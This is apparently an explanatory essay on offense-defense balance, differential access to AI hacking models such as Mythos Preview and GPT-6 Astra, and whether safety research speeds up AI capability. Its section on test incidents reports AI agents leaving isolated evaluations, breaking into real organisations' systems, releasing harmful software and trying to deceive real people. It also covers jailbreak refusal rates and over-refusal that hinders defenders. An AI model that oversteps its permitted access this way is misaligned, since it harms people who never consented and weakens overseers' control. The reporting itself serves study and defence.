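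An attacker has more to gain from a detection network than from an air filter. He could study a public system to find its gaps, or contaminate a sample to cause a panic. Once the network finds a new virus, vaccine makers need its genome, but publishing the genome also makes it available to anyone who might want to recreate the virus. Sandberg proposes that companies that make DNA to order improve their screening so that they refuse dangerous requests. This screening is also a protective technology that someone has to develop in time.

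Governments could also misuse the data. Wastewater testing already shows which drugs a town is taking, and Buterin's pocket air testers would produce a record of where people have been. He wants to protect the data with zero-knowledge proofs and *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person. With precautions like these, early detection probably still favours defenders by a wide margin, because an unnoticed outbreak is one of the biggest advantages an attacker could have.

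### When both sides spend more

A technology that favours the attacker today may favour the defender once both sides have invested more in it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and attacks on undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

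This can happen in a simplified version of the software case. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides search for them independently and with equal effort, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds a share s of the flaws, the attacker is left with 100 × s × (1 − s) usable flaws on average. The table lists effort relative to the first row and assumes each extra unit of effort finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws.

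| Effort by each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 22 | 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 44 | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 66 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

At first, extra effort by both sides mostly helps the attacker, who finds more flaws while the defender still misses most of them. Eventually, the defender has fixed nearly everything the attacker could find. Defending a border is similar. Small armies leave gaps for the attacker to look for, but as both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

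The last column shows that an attacker who needs only one usable flaw is almost certain to have it until both sides have found well over 90% of all flaws. The defender's eventual advantage also depends on a limited supply of flaws. If programmers keep adding new code, or users don't install the fixes, usable flaws don't run out. Defenders can improve their odds by searching first, which is one reason to restrict the early release of AI models that are good at finding flaws.

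Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that scaling effects may help explain the security implications of AI systems that mainly do more of what people can already do. A tool that multiplied everyone's effort by seven would help attackers at the top of the table and defenders in the middle. The same tool can therefore favour attackers in a poorly defended hospital network and defenders in a widely used operating system that experts have spent years searching for flaws.

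It is less clear that biological defenses scale as well as software does. A software company can send the same fix to a billion computers overnight, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Clean indoor air may be the closest equivalent, because once most buildings have it, it protects against many airborne diseases at once.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technologies shift the balance much. Part of his evidence is a graph of conflict deaths that shows no clear trend over the centuries. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths don't measure the balance. If attacking became twice as easy, countries might respond by spending more on defence or making more credible threats, and deaths could stay the same while everyone was poorer and more nervous. The graph also uses a logarithmic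 scale, on which a tenfold rise can look small.

A shift towards defence isn't always an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and use few resources. Both do worst in between, where peace requires many weapons and wars are large. A modest improvement in defence could therefore leave both states worse off if attackers start with a strong advantage. This result depends on rival states being able to deter each other, so it doesn't apply to a pandemic, where a partial defence still saves lives.

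### Competition for time

A country that delays a dangerous technology gains little if a rival then develops it. In the illustration with a ten-year gap, a five-year delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 10%. If a rival is two years behind and doesn't slow down, the danger arrives only two years later, and the chance falls only to 15%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when rival states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In its model, if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the lagging side isn't very capable, the lagging side doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Better relations could therefore provide some of the restraint that a treaty would. Speeding up protective technology needs less agreement, since no rival has to give anything up. Sandberg warns that this approach will meet opposition wherever people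 see funding as a fixed sum, because money for one field then comes out of another.

Buterin thought the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay was that there was too little time. Some AI safety researchers expected AI as capable as people within about three years and superintelligence three years after that. No one could refit the world's buildings and rewrite its software by then, so they argued that society must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin responded in 2025 with two proposals.

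The milder one is legal liability for harm. He would consider extending liability beyond the users and makers of an AI system to the owners of any equipment it hacks, which would give every company with a computer a reason to improve its security. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so the signatories couldn't keep a favoured company running while shutting down its rivals.

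Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI, which is a lot of central control for a philosophy that favours decentralisation. Buterin would presumably say that a power to stop everybody equally is hard to abuse for private gain. In the hazard illustration, a two-year pause reduces the risk from 18% to 15% if nothing else changes, and by more if people spend that time working on protections. Buterin thinks a year of wartime effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

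Some defences would also work less well against an AI system with harmful aims than against human attackers. An air filter removes a virus whoever released it, but most defences are designed for an outside attacker, and an AI system might be the one checking the sewage data, writing the software fixes or designing the vaccine. Human attackers usually want to survive, so the fear of catching the disease deters many of them, but it would not deter an AI system, which can't be infected. Sandberg thinks giving a powerful AI system good motives is more promising than trying to confine it. A method for doing this would be a safety technology rather than a defence, and it would have to be ready before the system it was meant for.

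## Giving defenders access first

In computer security, attackers and defenders often want the same technology. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that someone could use to break into a system. An AI model that finds one helps both the programmer who wants to repair it and the thief who wants to use it, so on its own the model is close to a symmetric weapon. *Differential access* means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a dual-use capability than likely attackers get. Unlike differential technology development, which changes the order in which technologies arrive, it changes the order in which people get the same technology.

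A developer can give defenders access first by screening applicants. Suppose 100 people apply to use a model that finds flaws. Ninety-five are defenders who would each do 1 unit of good, and five are attackers who would each do 50 units of harm. Admitting everyone would have a net benefit of 95 − 250 = −155 units. If screening stops 90% of the attackers but also 20% of the defenders, the developer admits 76 defenders and, on average, half an attacker. The net benefit is then 76 − 25 = +51 units, although 19 defenders are refused access.

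The other way is to give defenders access first. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the number the attacker could use rose from 9 to 25 when both sides went from finding 10% of the flaws to finding half. If only the defender gets the tool that allows this, the attacker can use 5. The attacker may get the tool later, but if the defender has found and fixed 90% of the flaws by then, the attacker can still use only 5.

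*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a game in which a developer decides when to give defenders and attackers its AI model. Defenders in that game benefit from being more capable than attackers, and gain little if both sides improve together. Equal access helps defenders more in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but only once both sides have searched very thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

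### Three levels of access

In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ee and colleagues explain how a developer could put this into practice. They describe three approaches:

- *Promote Access* suits low-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly, or encourages defenders to adopt it with early access or financial help.
- *Manage Access* suits medium risks. The developer checks who its users are and removes more of the safeguards for those it trusts more.
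- *Deny by Default* is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that lets a poorly funded hacker do what a state can do. Only a few defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

To choose between them, the developer first rates the model's skill in several areas of security, from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area. Ee and colleagues use skill as a stand-in for risk because a full risk assessment would also have to cover factors such as how easily attackers could adopt the model. They warn that others can make a model more capable after release by giving it extra tools or training.

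The developer then sets a goal and lists the defenders who could achieve it. The list is very long for a broad goal such as reducing flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. A narrower goal, such as catching flaws while programmers are still writing the code, limits the list to those programmers and the companies that supply their tools.

Finally, the developer ranks the candidates by *maturity*, meaning how secure they are and how well they could use the model, and by *criticality*, meaning how much depends on them. Large software companies such as Apple and Microsoft score high on both, and Ee and colleagues call them "keystone defenders". Many energy and water companies are critical but have few specialists. These two groups should get priority. Independent security researchers come next, along with others who are less critical themselves but can find flaws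 in widely used software.

The case for starting with large software companies is that their security affects everyone who uses their products. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers put malicious code into a routine update from one company and breached 18,000 organisations. A fix can also spread through an update. But attackers will try to steal access from the chosen defenders, who therefore need to be very secure.

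The energy and water companies are harder to include. Ee and colleagues want everyone with advanced access to meet minimum security standards and have the capacity to adopt the tools, which many of these companies lack. One solution they suggest is for a government or developer to keep the model and use it to test other organisations' defences for them.

Even Deny by Default gives some defenders access to a restricted model. If nobody could use the model for defence, rival states might build or steal a similar one while defenders had no experience with it. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this situation an "offensive overhang".

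### One flaw from discovery to repair

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library of encryption code. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker could use this exploit to forge the certificates that show a website is genuine and put up a convincing copy of a bank's site. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the case and what has to happen after such a discovery.

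First, Anthropic's staff or an outside security firm has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report. The maintainers, who are often volunteers in open-source projects, then design and test a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Anyone who distributes the code as part of a larger product has to pass the patch on, and users have to install it. The wolfSSL maintainers have released their patch, but it protects only the devices whose owners have installed it.

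A head start helps while a flaw is secret, because attackers without a comparable model are less likely to find it. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. By convention, people who find a flaw publish it after 90 days or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch becomes available. Once the flaw is published, a user who hasn't installed the patch may be in more danger than before anyone found it.

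A head start is wasted if defenders find flaws but don't fix them before attackers get the tool. Suppose the defender in the example uses the new tool to find 50 of the 100 flaws but fixes only 10. When attackers get the tool and find half of the remaining 90, they have 45 usable flaws. They would have had the same number if both sides had received the tool on the same day.

### Access programmes in 2026

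Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. They could use the model only for defensive work on their own software and open-source software. Other organisations brought the initial total to about 50. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet entry conditions.

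By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla, which was also testing the model, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May, and the model had flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical in severity. Of the 1,752 that people had checked, about 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

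By early June, maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws of all severities and fixed 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In September, Garrity checked Anthropic's public ledger on behalf of the security company VulnCheck (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). At that point Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, about a tenth of which had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, but Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

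OpenAI began with a broader programme, Trusted Access, which *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced in February. By April the company was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced a version of GPT-5.4 that was more permissive about security work. Trusted Access now governs who can use Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Applicants have to identify themselves and explain their professional use, and OpenAI intends the access only for systems they own, operate or have permission to test. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks won't prevent all misuse.

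OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Only a small group of testers can use all of its security features. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI plans to widen access later through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Restricting who can use a model doesn't stop it from causing harm while its developer tests it, so OpenAI also isolated its test environments.

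### How long the head start lasts

Attackers can catch up by using an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far behind these models are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compared two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older models whose developers control access. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had it attack simulated company networks. One network attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours.

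GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the network attack it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than a model seven months older that had never been at the frontier. AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

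If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict this, because Mythos was one of the largest jumps it had seen. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. The head start from Mythos may therefore last longer than seven months. Once it ends, attacks could become cheap. AISI compared Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both always solved, and calculated that at the developers' advertised prices each task cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, though actual costs may differ.

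Four to seven months is enough time to patch one flaw but may not be enough to patch thousands. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably covers only flaws that have been patched (75 out of 530 in May), so it will probably rise. Large companies can be slow too. Mosk's figures imply that, before the Glasswing companies had access, they typically took about 109 days to fix a flaw reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outside researchers' discoveries. They fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days.

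Suppose users need another 45 days to install a patch. The table shows how early a defender has to find a flaw for users to be safe before the head start ends.

| Time to patch | Head start of 120 days | Head start of 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | First 61 days | First 151 days |
| 109 days | Never early enough | First 56 days |

The 45-day figure comes from the usual convention for publishing flaws, and some users take much longer. The table also leaves out the time a flaw waits for someone to confirm and report it, which has been the bigger problem for open-source software. The ledger lists 202 fixes in five months, or about 40 a month. At that pace, maintainers would fix about 280 of the 26,153 findings in seven months, or roughly 1%. Using the dashboard's 421 fixes instead gives about 2%.

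### The first measured effects

Large companies with their own security teams have done better. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese ones, which Anthropic bars from using its models. In the six months after the launch, the Glasswing companies' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies', or about 36 more per company per month. The increase was at least as large for high-impact flaws, and Mosk found no sign that the companies had become slower to fix flaws that others reported to them. Other differences between American and Chinese companies may explain part of the gap. Relative to 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40%, though that comparison ended in May, before the programme expanded.

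Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. Mosk thinks defenders were finding flaws that attackers hadn't yet found. But in his comparison with large companies outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures double while the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the share halves. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing more flaws didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that it reduced attacks. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users had installed the patches.

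Some of the benefit reached companies without access. Independent researchers, who search companies' software for flaws in return for payment, had to compete with Mythos. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

### When good defence costs too much

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, model what happens when some defenders can't afford the best tools. In the basic version, attackers choose whether to attack and defenders choose whether to pay for a defence. Members of each side tend to copy whoever on their side is doing best. If attacks are common, defence is worthwhile when

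s(b + w) > c,

where s is the probability that the defence works, b is the benefit of avoiding a breach, w is the loss from a breach, and c is the cost of the defence.

In one example, a defence works 26% of the time and costs 0.20, b is 0.79 and w is 0.98. The left side is then 0.46, which is more than the defence costs, so defenders keep paying. Attackers keep attacking too, because an attack costs them 0.41 and brings in 0.67 on average. In another example, the defence works only 9% of the time and costs 0.34, but the left side is only 0.07, so defenders stop paying and the attacks continue.

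Bashir and colleagues then let defenders choose between strong, expensive AI tools and weak, cheap ones. Most choose the weak tools, so attacks persist. Next, they add a small group of committed defenders, such as government agencies, who always use the strong tools. More of the other defenders copy them, but defenders as a whole are no better off because the tools still cost too much. When a subsidy covers the committed defenders' extra costs, many more defenders use the strong tools and fewer attacks succeed.

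The subsidy has this effect because other defenders see the committed ones doing well and copy them. A real school that copied a subsidised agency would still have to pay the full price, so it might soon go back to the cheaper tool. Still, the model suggests that permission to use a tool is worth little to defenders who can't afford it.

### Who remains unprotected

Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets, and many can't afford even basic security tools. Ee and colleagues admit that differential access can widen the gap between these organizations and large companies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that restricting a model mostly affects those who can't get a substitute, including small-time criminals but also defenders with small budgets.

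Supporters reply that repairs reach people who never had access to the model. A school that uses Windows benefits from Microsoft's patches as long as it installs them. But Microsoft can't fix a mistake in how the school set up its own network. To fix that, the school needs either the tools or a company that will use them on its behalf. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access over six months, partly for state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

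Whole countries can also lack access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their security and argues that they are stronger together. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country can lose access to the best models because of their price, a lack of infrastructure or another state's export rules. Anthropic's bar on Chinese companies covers global suppliers such as Huawei and Lenovo, so their customers in other countries miss out too.

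Choosing who gets access first gives AI companies a lot of power. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners and OpenAI chose Astra's testers, and both companies sell AI to businesses. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which could tempt it to favour profitable customers over vulnerable ones. Lawfare adds that restricted access makes it harder to verify what a developer claims about its model. Independent tests such as AISI's can help verify those claims.

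OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) proposes giving defenders broad access, with more for those who have earned more trust. Clear published criteria would at least give rejected applicants a basis for appeal. Governments could decide who gets access instead, but some of them also carry out attacks. Ee and colleagues' examples of keystone defenders include the US National Security Agency, which also hacks foreign networks.

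Safeguards against attackers also hinder defenders, because a request to write an exploit can look the same from either. By August, many defenders were running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI responded by giving those it had vetted a more permissive version of GPT-5.6. Astra is stricter for ordinary users. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the protections may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

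At that refusal rate, about one request in twelve still gets through. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Identity checks help because they let the company close an attacker's account after a few suspicious requests. They can also let the company relax the safeguards for people it has approved, but an organisation that applies during an attack may not be able to wait for approval.

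Defenders who get access also need people who can use it. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that many defenders lack the expertise, the incentives or the trust in AI systems to adopt these tools. Ee and colleagues suggest giving priority to security companies that each protect hundreds of customers, so that one skilled team can serve many organisations. Anthropic is supporting a programme that helps open-source maintainers deal with bug reports, and has released a tool that uses its public models to search companies' own code for flaws and suggest fixes. Within three weeks, companies had used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic's ledger listed about a tenth as many fixes in open-source software after five months with Mythos, a more capable model. The companies' flaws may have been less serious, but Anthropic attributes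 the speed mostly to companies fixing their own code and not having to wait for volunteers.

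## Whether AI safety research has a small downside

Access programmes depend on safety research, such as testing how dangerous a model is before its developer decides who may use it. Safety research can make AI systems more powerful or easier to sell, and its experiments can harm people outside the laboratory. Its downside can therefore be larger than the time and money wasted on a failed project, so it may not be the asymmetric intervention it appears to be.

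### Capability spillover

*Capability spillover* is safety research's contribution, intended or not, to the general capability of AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call it "capabilities externalities". They don't think general capability is bad in itself. A more capable model may have fewer accidents, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

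Truthfulness is one of their examples. A developer can make a model more truthful by improving its accuracy, its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) or its honesty. Nearly all AI research already aims to improve accuracy, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capability, and to show this by measuring how much a method improves both a safety score and standard measures of capability. Researchers would then compare the safety gain with what ordinary progress would have brought anyway. If each extra point of capability normally comes with 2 extra points on a safety score, a method that adds 3 points of capability and 7 of safety has gained only 7 − 2 × 3 = 1 point of safety beyond the usual trend. A method that adds 4 points of safety and no capability has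 gained 4.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the most serious problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build them. That is sensible advice for a small team, since many others already work on general capability. But if a problem appears only in the most capable models, safety researchers who wait will start work on it after the danger has arrived.

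### Safetywashing

The two measurements are informative only if the safety score measures something other than capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tested whether common safety benchmarks meet this condition. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models, and used it as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, and the team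 treated anything below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
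| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. On others, more capable models did worse because they flattered users more or had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The results also depended heavily on the metric. Two common measures of calibration had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20.

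These figures are rough because they come from only 26 models. Even if the models were independent of each other, a measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. A measured correlation of 0.81 would still imply a true value of at least about 0.6, so the results for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are fairly reliable.

The study also shows that capability raises safety scores. This is the reverse of spillover, so it doesn't show that safety research raises capability. But it creates an incentive for spillover, because the easiest way to improve a score that tracks capability is often to make the model more capable. Researchers can avoid this by comparing safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept that, but they think people drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

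Later work has supported the general worry but weakened confidence in individual correlations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models readily lied under pressure. Honesty is a good target for safety research because increasing model size doesn't seem to improve it by itself.

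Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its score is

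F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models.

Wang and colleagues also found that correlations could largely disappear as they added models. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its ability to recognise harmless records was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. Two safety benchmarks seemed to conflict at first, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. A single correlation from a small group of models is therefore a poor reason to fund or drop a line of research.

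### The dispute over human feedback

Measurements on one model can't detect spillover that works through the market. The best-known dispute about such spillover concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite this kind of training as an example of spillover, because users prefer smarter models.

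Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate between AI systems, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought better methods of supervision would build on it. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which analysts estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after launch. Critics blamed the research for speeding up a dangerous technology, and Christiano defended it in 2023.

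He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until they have tried the simple solution and seen where it fails. Debate and similar proposals also use the same methods as RLHF, since they train a model on expensive human judgements. As for the harm, he thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His wild guess was that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

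He also doubted that delay would have helped much. If developers had held back RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might have been more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, so slowing progress early on would add little to that work. He still wanted researchers to justify each project by the failures it addresses, and didn't claim that all work on RLHF improves safety.

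The critics' main evidence was ChatGPT. They argued that its underlying model was not much better than ones already available, so most of its success must have come from RLHF. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and worried that it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that a free and convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF, and that the public would soon have noticed how good the models were anyway.

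Christiano and his critic disagreed less than they first seemed to. After they agreed that $10 billion was perhaps 2 to 5% of yearly AI investment, Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. The critic's estimate was higher partly because he thought this money went more directly into building powerful AI.

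These estimates cover the whole release, so the effect of RLHF also depends on how much of ChatGPT's success it explains. Someone who thinks the release saved two weeks and credits RLHF with 20% of that would estimate RLHF's share at about three days. Someone who thinks it saved twelve weeks and credits RLHF with 70% would estimate about two months. These figures aren't enough to determine whether the research was harmful, because RLHF also brought some safety work forward. In the hazard-gap model, the answer depends on whether the protections moved forward by more than the danger did.

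Of the facts that would help decide this question, the easiest to find out is how much RLHF added to the product. A developer could give users two versions of the same model in the same chat window, one trained to imitate good conversations and one trained with RLHF, and compare how often people return and how often the model embarrasses the company. The second measurement matters because RLHF may be most valuable for preventing bad answers. Critics pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for its hostility and which they guessed had not been trained with RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

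Another relevant fact is when other companies would have developed RLHF without the safety researchers. Plans and emails from the time might show this. If other companies would have developed it soon anyway, the researchers did less harm, but they also deserve less credit for any safety work that RLHF made possible, since that work would have started soon afterwards too. It would also help to know which later safety methods needed RLHF and whether they work on much more powerful systems, though the latter may remain unknown until such systems exist.

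### When the tests do harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were asked to find information hidden on a fictional network and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment.

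In the most serious case, the model obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One model continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic suspended its security tests and promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training and made organisational changes.

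The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, to measure the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including attempts to deceive real people into accepting harmful code. A volunteer caught the most serious attempt, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, though some of the tasks were misconfigured in a way that encouraged the agents to go out of bounds.

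AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each test. It is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, along with checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also plans to limit in advance what an agent could do if it ignored its instructions.

Less is known about Meta's case. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the breach to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague, so it told outsiders little about the harm or what Meta had changed. Willison (2026) reports that Google later confirmed that Gemini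 had broken into three companies in May. Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, and a mistake by a shared contractor can affect more than one company.

The known harm was small compared with what such models could do, but it fell on organisations that had not agreed to take part. It was also easy to miss, so a clean safety record is even weaker evidence of safety when nobody has checked the logs. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the company found it in July only because it went looking. The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

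In the tests, AISI saw an agent target real people with deception, without instructions to do so, more clearly than it ever had before. Developers need to know about this before they give agents more freedom. The agents' motives are less clear. In Anthropic's cases, the models mostly treated real targets as part of the exercise, and AISI can't yet say how far its agents did the same.

Out-Law News reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's report, since AISI doesn't sell models and had to admit its own failures. A more serious criticism is that the testers could have learned much of this with less risk by using a sealed copy of the internet with simulated users. This would have protected outsiders, although agents may behave differently if the copy is unconvincing.

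### Uncertainty about sign as a criterion

Funders often compare problems by their scale, how neglected they are, and how solvable they are. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a post on LessWrong, proposes also considering uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms. The writer worries, for example, about plans to train AI on signals from people's brains. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, raises similar doubts, presumably because the same knowledge could help people build stronger models.

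The proposal gives no formula, but a simple one would multiply the usual score by

p − (1 − p)h,

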